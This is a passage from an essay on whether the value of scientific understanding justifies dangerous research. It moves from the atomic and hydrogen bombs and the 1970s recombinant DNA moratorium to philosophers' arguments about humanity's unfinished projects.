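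Szilard stayed, but he never treated the value of physics as enough to decide what to publish, build or use. Early in 1939 he asked other physicists to keep their measurements of neutrons from fission secret so that Germany wouldn't benefit from them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published theirs anyway. Szilard then pressed for an American bomb. In July 1945, after Germany's defeat, he and dozens of colleagues in Chicago petitioned the president not to use it unless Japan knew the terms of surrender in detail and had refused them.

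The government had already asked four senior physicists, Oppenheimer among them, whether to use the bomb on Japan. They replied that being scientists did not especially qualify them to answer, but said they doubted that exploding a bomb over a desert would impress anyone.

### Learning only by building

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Two months later, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, which they called the "super". Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee (1949), and all eight members present advised against the effort. The same report recommended expanding the production of material for atomic bombs, so they were not opposed to nuclear weapons as such. But they expected the super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs, and they saw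 no upper limit, because adding more of a cheap fuel would make a bigger explosion. Six of them wrote that the super might become a weapon of genocide.

Learning and building were much harder to separate here than they had been with fission. The committee knew of no experiment short of a full test that would add much confidence in a design. Further theory would help but couldn't settle whether such a bomb would work, so the only way to find out was to build and fire one.

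Oppenheimer and the rest of the majority concluded that mankind would be "far better off not to have a demonstration" that the hydrogen bomb was feasible, at least until world opinion changed. Someone who thinks it is always good to find out what the realities are would count learning whether the bomb was feasible as a reason to build it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi, in a separate opinion, called even the knowledge of how to construct it a danger to humanity. They wanted the United States to invite other nations to pledge not to develop such weapons, and they thought it highly probable that existing instruments would detect a test by a country that broke the pledge.

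The test would have taught physicists little of the kind of thing that Ross valued, so Oppenheimer's position need not contradict his 1945 statement that nobody can be a scientist without believing that it is good to learn. According to *The Cosmos in Your Pocket*, physicists had first studied the relevant reactions to explain how stars get their energy. The test would have shown whether a particular machine worked, and the committee knew of no use for the machine except in war.

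Truman overruled the committee and announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue (*John Ward*, 2020). In 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, and the first full test followed in November 1952.

In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer should keep his access to nuclear secrets, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the issues. He testified that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton later borrowed Oppenheimer's phrase when people asked about the dangers of his work.

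Oppenheimer was explaining why he found it hard to imagine the committee writing in the same tone if its members had known in 1949 what they knew by early 1951. But in the same testimony, as Polenberg prints it, he said that they had objected because they didn't like the weapon, not because they thought it impossible to make. In that case, news of a workable design gave them no reason to drop their objection and should have made them more worried.

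He also gave a better reason for changing his mind. With the new technical insight, he said, the committee would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the hydrogen bomb out of Soviet hands, so American restraint would have achieved little. This argument about rivals would work equally well for an ugly design, but it may not have been correct. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, later reassessed the decision in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and judged that the committee's opposition had been basically right.

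### Bridgman's case for science without handicaps

After the war, many scientists wanted to be free of the controls they had worked under. In 1947 Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist and Nobel laureate, argued that understanding nature challenges us to the limit of our abilities, and that in accepting this challenge "man can dare to accept no handicaps". For this reason, he considered scientific freedom essential and artificial limits on scientists' tools or subject matter unthinkable.

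Freedom of inquiry means that researchers may choose their questions without outside restriction. Bridgman wanted the same freedom for their tools, but setting off a chain reaction in a city might endanger people in a way that asking how one works does not. His premise also shows at most that restrictions make discovery harder. To conclude that scientists should accept none, he needs to add that nothing else matters as much as discovery. Although he ignored misuse here, in 1939 he had closed his laboratory to visitors from totalitarian states so that their governments couldn't exploit his work.

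In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, Heather Douglas (2003) takes Bridgman to mean that knowledge is so valuable that society must excuse scientists from thinking about the harm their work could do. She begins her reply with the duties everyone has. A person who knowingly creates an unreasonable risk is reckless, and one who should have noticed the risk but didn't is negligent. Someone who burns the brush off a field in a dry summer is responsible if the fire spreads, whether he saw the danger and didn't care or never thought about it.

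A job can sometimes release a person from an ordinary duty. Defence lawyers needn't report a past crime that a client confesses to them, although other people should. This is acceptable only because the legal system gives someone else the job of uncovering crimes. Heather Douglas points out that nobody has the corresponding job of considering the dangers of scientists' work, so when scientists ignore those dangers, nobody else is considering them.

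She also denies that truth outranks every other value. Testing a chemical on children under controlled conditions might be the best way to learn what it does to the human body, but no decent parent would hand over a child for that. This example refutes the claim that knowledge always comes first, but she doesn't try to settle how much knowledge is worth when it competes with smaller harms. She thinks that most research should continue and that a convincing case for forbidding an inquiry is rare.

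Her example of scientists behaving responsibly is the atmospheric calculation, which she credits to the physicist Hans Bethe. She asks who else could have foreseen the danger and shown that there was nothing to worry about. She uses this to argue that scientists can either think about the dangers themselves or let outsiders do it. Outsiders, she says, would need to follow the research at every stage and have the authority to change it, which would destroy scientists' independence.

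Heather Douglas is right that outsiders would probably not have thought of the risk that nitrogen might burn. But being best able to notice the danger and calculate the safety factor gave the physicists no special right to decide what chance of extinction everyone else should bear. Outsiders could have reviewed the decision whether to fire the device without supervising every measurement. Douglas accepts that scientists can share part of the responsibility, as they do with ethics boards for research on human subjects, and a single dangerous test seems a good candidate for that kind of review. Secrecy would have made it difficult in 1945, since hardly anyone outside the project knew about the test.

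### Four arguments for ignoring misuse

Scientists who accept all this about accidents may still think that what other people do with their results is not their concern. Thomas Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, calls this view scientific isolationism. It differs from the view that the state should leave science alone, since a biologist might oppose all censorship and still wonder whether she should publish the recipe for a virus. Douglas reads Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark as a form of isolationism, because Oppenheimer was partly defending himself and so presumably meant that it is acceptable for scientists to go ahead, not just that they do.

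Thomas Douglas starts with a presumption against isolationism. People expect arms manufacturers to consider who will use their weapons, and they expect something similar from a company whose cleaning chemicals can also go into illegal drugs. Scientific knowledge is also a tool with good and bad uses, so scientists need an argument for treating it differently, and Douglas examines four.

One argument is that scientists may not need to ask what their research will lead to, because knowledge has final value, meaning it is good for its own sake. But terrible effects could still outweigh that value. The argument works only if final value overrides nearly everything else, and then governments should pay for hospitals and schools only as far as these help science to progress, which hardly anyone believes. This argument is the closest to Oppenheimer's in 1945, and it fails even for research that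 yields far more understanding than the bomb did.

Another argument is that scientists can't know what they will discover, let alone how people will use it. Thomas Douglas agrees that prediction is difficult but thinks it can still be useful. Misuse is more likely when there is a clear way to turn a result into a weapon and a group is known to want one. A government considering selling rifles to rebels in a civil war also faces great uncertainty, and nobody thinks this entitles it to ignore what the rebels might do. The argument is stronger as an objection about time, because a scientist who investigated the possible uses of every experiment would have little time left for experiments. But a specialist agency could do much of that work, and simple rules of thumb take almost no time to apply.

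Scientists also say that if they don't do the work, somebody else soon will. Thomas Douglas treats this as partly a factual question and offers some evidence against it. In January 2012, researchers who had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets agreed with others in their field to stop such work for 60 days. Any of them could have broken the pause, but it lasted a year, which may be long enough to prepare new rules or defences. Douglas adds that a scientist may have reason not to join a group that does wrong even if her own contribution makes no difference. Rotblat's departure, for example, probably didn't delay the bomb, but it ended his part in making it. If a determined rival is close behind, the case for holding back is weaker, because restraint may not prevent the harm.

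Thomas Douglas thinks the most promising argument for excusing scientists from thinking about misuse is that society can divide moral work as it divides other work. Scientists would pursue the truth while expert bodies decided which research was too dangerous. Scientists wouldn't have to duplicate the experts' work, and one body could assess a whole class of research at once. Douglas finds this argument plausible for most research, but it works only if the expert bodies do their part, and he thinks that in many fields they don't. Even where they do, asking scientists to make a quick check when the danger is clear and severe would take little effort and might prevent a disaster. So the argument mainly excuses scientists when the risk of misuse is low.

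The four physicists told the government in 1945 that they had no special competence to judge the use of the bomb. They were relying on a division of this kind between themselves and the government, which had ordered the bomb and was about to drop it.

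## Genetic engineering and the limits of inquiry, 1974 to 1982

In July 1974, eleven American biologists publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop doing certain experiments, although the experiments had not yet harmed anyone. Unlike the physicists who built the atomic bomb and left its use to the government, these biologists wanted their own field to hold back, because they couldn't tell how dangerous the work was.

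### Joining DNA from different species

Bacteria make enzymes that cut DNA at particular short sequences. Some of these enzymes leave ends that stick to any other DNA cut the same way, so a biologist can join a piece of frog DNA to a piece of bacterial DNA. The result is called recombinant DNA. If the bacterial piece is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, the frog gene is copied with it. A single cell can produce billions of descendants overnight, all carrying the gene.

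This gave biologists enough of a single animal gene to study closely, which had been very hard before. In 1975 the organizers of a conference on the technique wrote that it had remarkable potential for understanding the basic chemistry of cells. They expected practical uses but admitted there were none yet. The discovery argument was therefore much stronger here than for the bomb. Within a few years, cloned genes helped biologists learn that animal genes often come in separated pieces, which hardly anyone had expected.

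The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a tumour virus into *E. coli* but dropped the plan when colleagues objected. According to *Doomsday*, Time's report on the controversy, Berg was shocked to find two years later that other scientists were planning similar experiments.

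*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), asked scientists to defer two kinds of work. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The letter also advised caution, but not a halt, in work with DNA from animals. It conceded that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that the pause might mean abandoning some worthwhile experiments.

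Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the moratorium. The biologists who called for it had an easier task than Szilard had when he tried to keep fission measurements secret, because they were asking for a short delay and no war was approaching.

### Containment to match the risk

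About 150 scientists and some lawyers met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. They could learn how dangerous the new bacteria were only by making some. *Trust in Science* quotes one participant, Philippe Kourilsky, who described "concentric circles of ignorance" and asked how anyone could find out without taking a minimum of risk.

They chose to let most of the work go ahead behind barriers, with stronger barriers for experiments that seemed more dangerous. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment.

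| Level of risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazards accurately and expect very little danger | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that should not make the host noticeably more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | The result might well cause disease or disrupt an ecosystem | Gloves, low air pressure to keep germs in, hosts that grow poorly outside the lab |
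| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested hosts |

Most frog DNA belonged at the low level. DNA from monkeys and other warm-blooded animals needed at least the moderate level, because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people.

The most important barrier was biological. Researchers could breed bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and the participants thought this might make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. As a hypothetical example, if a bacterium had a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping and an escaped one had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, the chance of both would be one in a billion. The real probabilities were unknown, so Berg and colleagues insisted that researchers test the weakened bacteria before relying on them.

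They still wanted to defer some experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

The plan depended on being able to start small. A biologist could learn a good deal from a few drops of weakened bacteria, while physicists had to set off a full explosion to learn whether a hydrogen bomb worked.

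### Why both sides claim Asilomar

The US National Institutes of Health turned the Asilomar plan into detailed rules in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years. In one set of tests, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and found the bacteria far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The standard laboratory strain also survived poorly in the human gut. In October 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria. Ordinary gene cloning in *E. coli* has caused no known outbreak of disease.

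Supporters of precaution say that scientists noticed a possible danger, paused, found a safe way to proceed and lost very little. Their critics say the danger was imaginary and the rules slowed useful work for years. James Watson signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it.

The lack of outbreaks under strict rules can't settle whether the common experiments were safe, because either harmless bacteria or good containment would explain it. The lack of outbreaks after the rules were loosened is much better evidence that they were safe. But that doesn't make the moratorium a mistake. Someone with a strange lump is right to have it examined even if it proves harmless, provided the examination is a small burden. The moratorium lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, so it seems a reasonable precaution given what biologists knew in 1974. The critics have a better case against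 the rules of the late 1970s, which remained strict as evidence of safety grew.

The safety of ordinary cloning does not extend to every use of the technique. Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, lists later work that caused more concern, including a published method for making mousepox more dangerous, which might also work on smallpox.

The Asilomar participants concentrated on accidents, left aside weapons and the alteration of human genes, and decided mostly among themselves. Daniel Callahan, the director of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, told a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977 that the public must have a central role in making policy. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had just tried giving the public such a role. It stopped some of the research at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents, none of them a specialist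 in the field, questioned scientists for months. The panel then recommended letting the work continue with a few extra safeguards. Scientists in Cambridge kept their independence, although Heather Douglas feared that outside control would destroy it.

### Knowledge that comes too early

Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist at the California Institute of Technology, was less willing to trust containment. In *An Inquiry Into Inquiry* (1976), he pointed out that new organisms reproduce, so an escape might be impossible to reverse. He then asked, more radically, whether people would do better not to find out some things, even when the research itself endangers nobody.

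He gave four examples. Contact with aliens might reveal beings as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees, and scientists would be crushed to learn that somebody already had the answers. Easier isotope separation would make electricity slightly cheaper and bombs far easier to build. A simple method of choosing a baby's sex could leave a society with too many boys or girls. He also doubted that it was desirable to keep everyone as young as possible for as long as possible, which Congress had described as a great goal of research on ageing.

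Sinsheimer called it "very largely a cop-out" for scientists to leave society to decide how to use their discoveries. He thought a free-enterprise society would adopt almost anything that gave pleasure, made a profit or seemed to strengthen its defences. He also thought a society controlled tightly enough to prevent this would be a bad place for science, so the easiest time to stop a harmful application might be before anyone made the discovery.

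Robert Sinsheimer wanted to guide and pace research more than to ban it permanently. In *The Presumptions of Science* (1978), he preferred to call some knowledge "inopportune" rather than forbidden, and suggested that discoveries might have to come in the right order, as genes must switch on in sequence in an embryo. The comparison is weak because natural selection has tested the embryo's sequence over countless generations, but nobody has a tested sequence for discoveries.

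Only the example about aliens is an objection to understanding itself. The others are objections to giving people a new power, so someone could accept them and still think all understanding is good.

### If nobody can predict the results

David Baltimore had signed the 1974 letter and helped organize Asilomar, so he accepted limits on hazardous experiments. But in *Limiting science*, Baltimore (1978) argued that society should set only the pace of basic research, for example through its budget, and leave the directions to scientists. He replied to Sinsheimer that nobody can predict the results of basic research well enough to steer it away from harm, and that trying to do so would probably block good work and miss the dangerous discovery.

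Sinsheimer's example of choosing a baby's sex gives each of them some support. From the 1980s, many parents in China and India used a new technology, the ultrasound scanner, to avoid having daughters, and the share of boys rose sharply. Sinsheimer had foreseen this harm, but stopping research on sex selection would not have prevented it, because doctors had adopted the scanners to check on pregnancies.

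Baltimore's argument is weaker when researchers are trying to build something specific. A team working on cheaper isotope separation may fail, but people already know what the method could do if it worked.

Unpredictability also makes it harder to promise benefits. The arrangement that Baltimore defended owed much to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime research and argued in 1945 that pure science would lead to health, jobs and military security. Sarewitz (2016) calls this a lie, though perhaps more a seductive use of what people already believed than a deliberate deception. Bush's argument worked, since federal spending on basic research grew about twentyfold after inflation between 1953 and 2012. Defenders of such spending often say that research that looks useless turns out to be useful. Bergström replies that anyone who counts unexpected benefits in favour of research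 must also count unexpected harms against it.

Michael Dummett, the philosopher who thought people would be better off if science had stopped in 1900 or 1920, shared Baltimore's premise that nobody can foresee the applications of any research, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In a passage that Bergström quotes, Dummett recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford reportedly thanked God that his work had no practical use. Since some applications will certainly be horrible, Dummett thought there were overwhelming grounds for stopping all research if that were possible.

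Stopping all research isn't possible, so in *Ought Research to be Unrestricted?* (1981) he proposed something milder. He thought adequate safeguards were impossible, but that fairly independent bodies in charge of state funding could discourage research that seemed likely to do harm. This is hard to square with his premise that nobody can foresee the applications of any research. If that is true, the funding bodies can't pick out the harmful kinds. If they can make a rough guess, there is less reason to want all research stopped.

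We can't infer from the unpredictability of research whether its results will be good or bad on balance. Baltimore and Dummett both also had to judge the record of science, and they judged it very differently.

### What Mill's argument protects

Dummett also distinguished the freedom to inquire from the freedom to tell the public what one has found. He based the second on free speech, or on people's right to knowledge that their society has gained, especially at public expense. In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of free speech, John Stuart Mill argued that an opinion the authorities silence may be true, and that they would have to be infallible to be sure it isn't. He added that even a false opinion may contain part of the truth, and that people who never hear their beliefs challenged forget the reasons for them.

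This is a powerful argument against banning ideas about genes, including unpleasant ones. But Mill also wrote that "no one pretends that actions should be as free as opinions". In his example, a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the police may punish a man who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. By the same reasoning, a biologist's right to argue that a certain gene would make a virus more contagious does not give her the right to make the virus.

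A defender of free inquiry can answer that scientists challenge opinions by doing experiments. If the law forbids an experiment, a false belief about the gene may survive because nobody can test it. This is a good reason to restrict as few experiments as possible and to look for safer ways of testing the same belief. It doesn't support Bridgman's demand that scientists accept no handicaps, because Mill allowed society to restrain actions that harm other people, and those living near the laboratory haven't agreed to the experiment.

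Publishing can also come close to acting. For example, a full recipe for a dangerous virus does more to help someone make the virus than to help readers decide what is true.

Kitcher sees a limit to inquiry even where no experiment is physically dangerous. He argues that Mill valued free discussion largely because it helps people choose and pursue their own idea of a good life. Some research, such as work purporting to show that a disadvantaged group is less intelligent, may damage that freedom for the people it describes, especially if the public believes weak evidence too readily. Dummett also used research on IQ and heredity as an example. Kitcher still opposes legal bans because people would take a ban as a sign that the authorities were hiding the truth.

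### Jonas and the wager on humanity

Hans Jonas, a German-born American philosopher, thought that modern science, once a matter of opinion, had largely become a matter of action. His main book on the subject, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, appeared in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. His argument has six steps.

1. Scientists could claim complete freedom as long as science was contemplation, which leaves the world as it was.
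2. Modern research depends on technology and acts on the world. To join frog DNA to a plasmid, for example, is to make an organism that did not exist before.
3. Scientists are therefore responsible for what their research does, as other people are for their actions.
4. Technology can now affect all of humanity, and its effects reach further than anyone can foresee.
5. Nobody may gamble with the existence or the essential nature of humanity as a whole.
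6. So when forecasts about such a gamble conflict, people should act on the bad one.

Ehni notes that Jonas exempted mathematics and cosmology, which he thought were still contemplative. The imaginary telescope that might explode would not be exempt, because the danger comes from the instrument itself.

Jonas defended the fifth step by asking what people may stake in a wager. He held that a person may risk their own life, and a leader may sometimes risk a great deal to save a nation from destruction. But nobody may risk everything merely to make a tolerable world better, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. By this reasoning, discovery doesn't justify risking everything, because humanity can survive without understanding more, however wonderful that would be. Compton, by contrast, was weighing the risk of igniting the atmosphere against defeat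 by the Nazis.

Jonas called his method a "heuristics of fear", meaning a way of finding things out through fear. He thought people recognize what they don't want sooner than what they do want. According to Dinneen (2014) in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, Jonas held that people have a duty to imagine distant disasters and then to let themselves be moved by them. Ordinary fear won't do this, since nobody alive will share the fate of people born in three hundred years. If we imagine a world of genetically redesigned people, what horrifies us might show us which parts of human nature we want to keep.

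### Does the rule forbid too much?

People can easily imagine a chain of events that leads from almost any new technology to human extinction. For example, insulin-making bacteria might swap genes with another gut microbe and start an unstoppable plague. If a story like this is enough to invoke Jonas's rule, the rule forbids nearly every new technology.

Jonas's rule covers only threats to humanity as a whole. The neighbours of a chemical plant face a serious danger, but the rule doesn't prevent them from weighing it against the benefits. Jonas also wanted a science of forecasting to supply the bad scenarios, so not every frightening story should count, but it is hard to decide which ones do. For example, Konopinski's calculation about the atmosphere left a remote chance of disaster. If that chance was enough to forbid the Trinity test, hardly any calculation could ever be enough to justify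 going ahead with anything. If it wasn't, some risks to humanity are small enough to accept, and Jonas needed to say how small they must be.

Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, defends the stricter reading. He says that for Jonas the mere possibility of the worst is enough, and that rules balancing precaution against economic cost are too weak for what is at stake. Jonas also believed that some uncertainty would never go away, so waiting for better science would not always help. This explains why Jonas refused to rely on probabilities, but not how to choose between two courses of action when each might end in disaster.

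That problem arises whenever both research and ignorance are dangerous. Suppose a laboratory wants to study a deadly virus so that a vaccine will be ready if the virus spreads. One forecast is that the virus will escape from the laboratory and kill nearly everyone. Another is that it will spread naturally and kill nearly everyone while nobody knows how to stop it. Giving priority to the bad forecast doesn't settle whether to do the research, because both forecasts are bad.

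Jonas had part of an answer. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972) he argued that people have a duty to seek knowledge that matches the power of their actions, so he can't have wanted less research in every field. His account of wagers also allows people to take large risks to prevent a greater evil. A defender could therefore permit the virus research if it was more likely to prevent the catastrophe than to cause it. This position is sensible, but it requires comparing probabilities, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

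In practice, Jonas was more moderate than his rule. Ehni reports that Jonas thought it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to ban a kind of research worldwide or keep its results secret, and suggested a moratorium as a practical measure. A pause gives people time to look for a safer experiment, as the biologists did in 1974.

He also wrote that the "prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," in a passage that the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes, and he thought it unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things had turned out well. That is a good reply to people who laugh at the fears of 1974. But nobody can learn from a warning that can never turn out to be wrong. The tests on mice were valuable because they could have shown that the fear was justified.

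Critics have also accused Jonas of favouring dictatorship, because he wondered whether only a benevolent tyranny, perhaps with the help of a useful lie, could save the environment. Dinneen replies that these passages are themselves meant to frighten readers into changing their ways while they are still free to do so. That may clear Jonas of the charge, but it also gives readers a reason to wonder which of his other warnings he exaggerated for effect.

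In lines that Dinneen quotes, Jonas called dedication to knowledge "an ethical good in itself" and said that it can make scientists better people. But he thought that science could be an end in itself only for the few people devoted to it, and that their inner gains don't reach the general public. If he was right, the value of understanding for its own sake gives everyone else little reason to share the danger.

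## Science as humanity's unfinished business, 1978 to 2025

Unlike Jonas, some philosophers have treated science as a project of all humanity, because each generation continues work that earlier ones left unfinished. Their arguments best support the premise that understanding is a collective purpose. But these philosophers were trying to explain why human extinction would be bad, which affects how much danger their arguments can justify.

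The idea of unfinished business began with *On maximizing happiness* (Bennett, 1978), which argued that creating a miserable person is wrong because it causes misery for an actual person. Bennett didn't think the happiness of merely possible people was a reason to create them, so he couldn't object to extinction on the usual ground that it would prevent a vast number of happy lives. But he still wanted humanity to continue. In a passage that Knutzen quotes, he said he felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because it had been exciting and some of its long endeavours were incomplete. He suggested that people might have a duty to finish "important business", though other duties could outweigh it. He ultimately regarded his wish for humanity to continue as a personal preference.

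In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that killing the last 1% of humanity would be far worse than killing the first 99%, and he thought two very different groups would agree. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, which Parfit called the "ideal goods", a phrase he borrowed from Sidgwick. They would say that the highest achievements in these areas lie in future centuries. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If human history lasted that long and were compressed into a day, everything so far would take up less than a second.

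Parfit didn't choose between the two groups' reasons. He considered non-religious ethics the least advanced of the arts and sciences and expected the greatest progress there. Science is only one of the ideal goods, so even the second group would not automatically favour an experiment that advanced physics at the expense of justice.

### A project with a goal

Knutzen developed Bennett's remark into a theory in 2023. He begins with the human ability to build on what others have learned. Chimpanzees live much as they did millions of years ago, and early humans took about a million years to get from one kind of stone tool to the next. People have learned far faster in the last few centuries, and he sees no sign that they are close to learning all they could.

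Knutzen then asks what reason humanity could have to continue at all. Feeding the hungry may be more important than launching another space probe, but it is a reason to look after whoever exists, not to ensure that there are people in the future. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason for humanity to continue. So he thinks humanity is worth continuing for goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty, and that justice should guide how people continue it. He doesn't infer that discovery is more urgent than justice, and builders of risky technology can't infer it from his argument either.

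His main example is science, which he says has a clear goal, to comprehend nature systematically. People may never reach it, because parts of nature may be incomprehensible or human minds too limited, but they can get closer. Art seems different, because people can make it indefinitely and it would be odd to ask when they will finish. After visiting the prehistoric paintings at Lascaux, Picasso reportedly said that artists had learned nothing in twelve thousand years.

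Knutzen uses this contrast to separate two kinds of value. Perpetuation-value is the value of keeping a good thing going, as villagers do when they hold a festival every summer. Progress-value is the value of completing a project or moving it closer to completion, as surveyors do when they map another stretch of an unknown coast. He adds that a project has progress-value only if its goal is worth reaching. A climber has no reason to continue to the top just because she has started. The argument therefore depends on something like Ross's claim that understanding is good in itself, and can't replace that claim.

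Knutzen next explains how people who never see the end of a project can share in its success. In a relay race, one runner crosses the finishing line but the whole team wins. Knutzen imagines a race so long that the early runners die before it ends, and says that they still help to win it. Tycho Brahe's measurements of the planets, for example, allowed Johannes Kepler to work out the shape of their orbits, and Isaac Newton explained those orbits after both men were dead. Kant had already said that reason develops fully only in the species, but his argument assumed that nature has aims, while Knutzen's relies only on ordinary facts about how people learn from one another.

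He also thinks it would be strangely narcissistic to care about humanity's achievements mainly because one had made a tiny contribution to them. Someone who contributes nothing to science can still be glad that others will take it further.

### Discoveries that make nobody happier

A utilitarian could accept all this and say that scientific progress matters because it improves people's lives. Knutzen replies that a history can be meaningful in a way that doesn't reduce to anyone's welfare. He builds on the philosopher Susan Wolf's claim that a meaningful life is not the same as a happy one. Parents want their child's life to be meaningful, for instance, but few would want it to be as meaningful as possible if the child had to give up everything else that is good for them.

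To apply this to humanity, he imagines that a million years from now culture has gone as far as it can. People still have friends, make art and enjoy thinking about the quantum world, so their individual lives may be full of meaning. But no further interesting progress is possible, so in another sense the future has less meaning than it might have had.

Then he supposes that scientific progress would leave future people no better off. He thinks finding a single theory of all the physical forces would still be meaningful for them, and that he can judge this without knowing how well off they are. Like Ross's comparison of two equally happy worlds, this may show that discovery counts for something, but not how much.

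He also compares a long history in which culture achieves little with a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full potential. Average welfare is the same in both, so the longer history contains more total welfare. He thinks the choice between them could be hard, and if it is, meaning isn't the same thing as welfare. Owen Clifton gives a related reason to doubt that happiness is all that matters, in the abstract on the Queen's University website. It seems terrible to lose a utopian future but not a dystopian one, even though the dystopia could contain more total happiness.

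An obvious objection is that progress is pointless if it benefits nobody. Knutzen raises it himself when he imagines a chain of people holding lights. The lights would make a beautiful pattern from space, but nobody is there to see it, and the people holding them gain nothing. He agrees that they have no reason to bother. The worry is that the growth of science over thousands of years is a similar pattern.

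He answers that anyone who calls science pointless unless it raises welfare is assuming the view he rejects. He adds that science differs from the case in the thought experiment because it aims at something worthwhile and can give meaning to the lives of those who take part. This is a fair reply when people understand the results, because then somebody sees the pattern, but it is less convincing for results that nobody understands. The appeal to the participants' lives also brings back some of the personal benefits that the thought experiment was meant to leave out.

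### Keeping what we have

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, also argues that people depend on a future they won't see. He uses "afterlife" to mean the life of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most people would be deeply dismayed and lose interest in many of their projects. Cancer research would suffer because a cure may be a long way off and most of its value lies in helping many people over a long time. He is less sure whether historians and theoretical physicists would carry on as before.

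This supports the comparison with a relay. People happily work towards goals they don't expect anyone to reach in their lifetime, but they may stop if they learn that nobody will be there to continue the work.

Scheffler, however, emphasizes preservation. He thinks valuing something almost always involves wanting it to last, and he describes traditions as a way for people to protect what they value beyond a single lifetime. Members of a tradition are custodians of its values for their successors. Knutzen objects that this gives progress no value of its own, so that as far as each generation is concerned, culture might as well stand still. People who happen to care about scientific progress will want it to continue, but only because it is one of the things they value.

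People who hold one view want to preserve humanity's accumulated work, while people who hold the other want to finish one part of it. The two groups might disagree about how to spend money, but neither would want to risk destroying that work.

A review in Boston Review of Scheffler's lectures warns against making the value of the present depend too heavily on the future. If people can live worthwhile lives only when others live worthwhile lives after them, then the last generation cannot, so neither can the generation before it, and so on back to the first. Since humanity will end some day, nobody's life would ever have been worthwhile. The review compares this to a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with money from later ones.

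The same reasoning applies to science. If Newton's work were worthwhile only as a step towards a completed physics, and nobody ever completed it, he would have wasted his time. Knutzen avoids this conclusion by valuing progress that falls short of the goal. But then past discoveries keep their value whatever happens next. The Boston Review piece ends by suggesting that if even a few people come close to a joyful comprehension of nature, this may be enough to make the human enterprise worthwhile, and everything later is a bonus. Anyone who agrees has less reason to take a desperate risk for the next theory.

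### If history is like a life

Wolf says that people's lives become meaningful when they actively engage in worthwhile projects they care about. In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) grants for the sake of argument that a whole history can also be meaningful, and asks what follows if it becomes meaningful in the same way.

One problem with Knutzen's theory is that it gives no reason to want humanity to survive if people have completed science and every other worthwhile project with a goal, or if they never began any. He acknowledges that this sounds implausible and says that there could be other reasons in those cases. Masny thinks we can avoid the problem by following Wolf, who counts creating art and improving the lives of people and animals as worthwhile projects. Nobody can finish art the way builders can finish the Sagrada Família, the Barcelona church begun in the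 1880s. Most countries have outlawed slavery but still need to enforce the law. Even if humanity had never tried to understand anything, it would have a reason to start, just as a person who drifts through life has a reason to find something worth doing.

Masny also doubts that how long a project takes affects how meaningful it is. In one future he imagines, billions of people complete science in fifty years. In another, the same number of people make the same effort, but only a few work at any one time and the job takes five thousand years. He judges the two histories equally meaningful. He doesn't discuss dangerous technology, but if he is right, its builders can't use the meaning of the achievement as a reason to hurry, because finishing sooner adds nothing to it.

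Masny adds that, on Wolf's account, people want enough meaning in their lives, but perhaps not as much as possible. If the same is true of history, it might at some point become meaningful enough, and further discoveries would then justify less risk than earlier ones did. Masny leaves open whether that would ever happen. All of his conclusions depend on the analogy between a history and a life, and he says that if the analogy fails, Knutzen needs a new account of what makes a history meaningful.

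### How much does it count?

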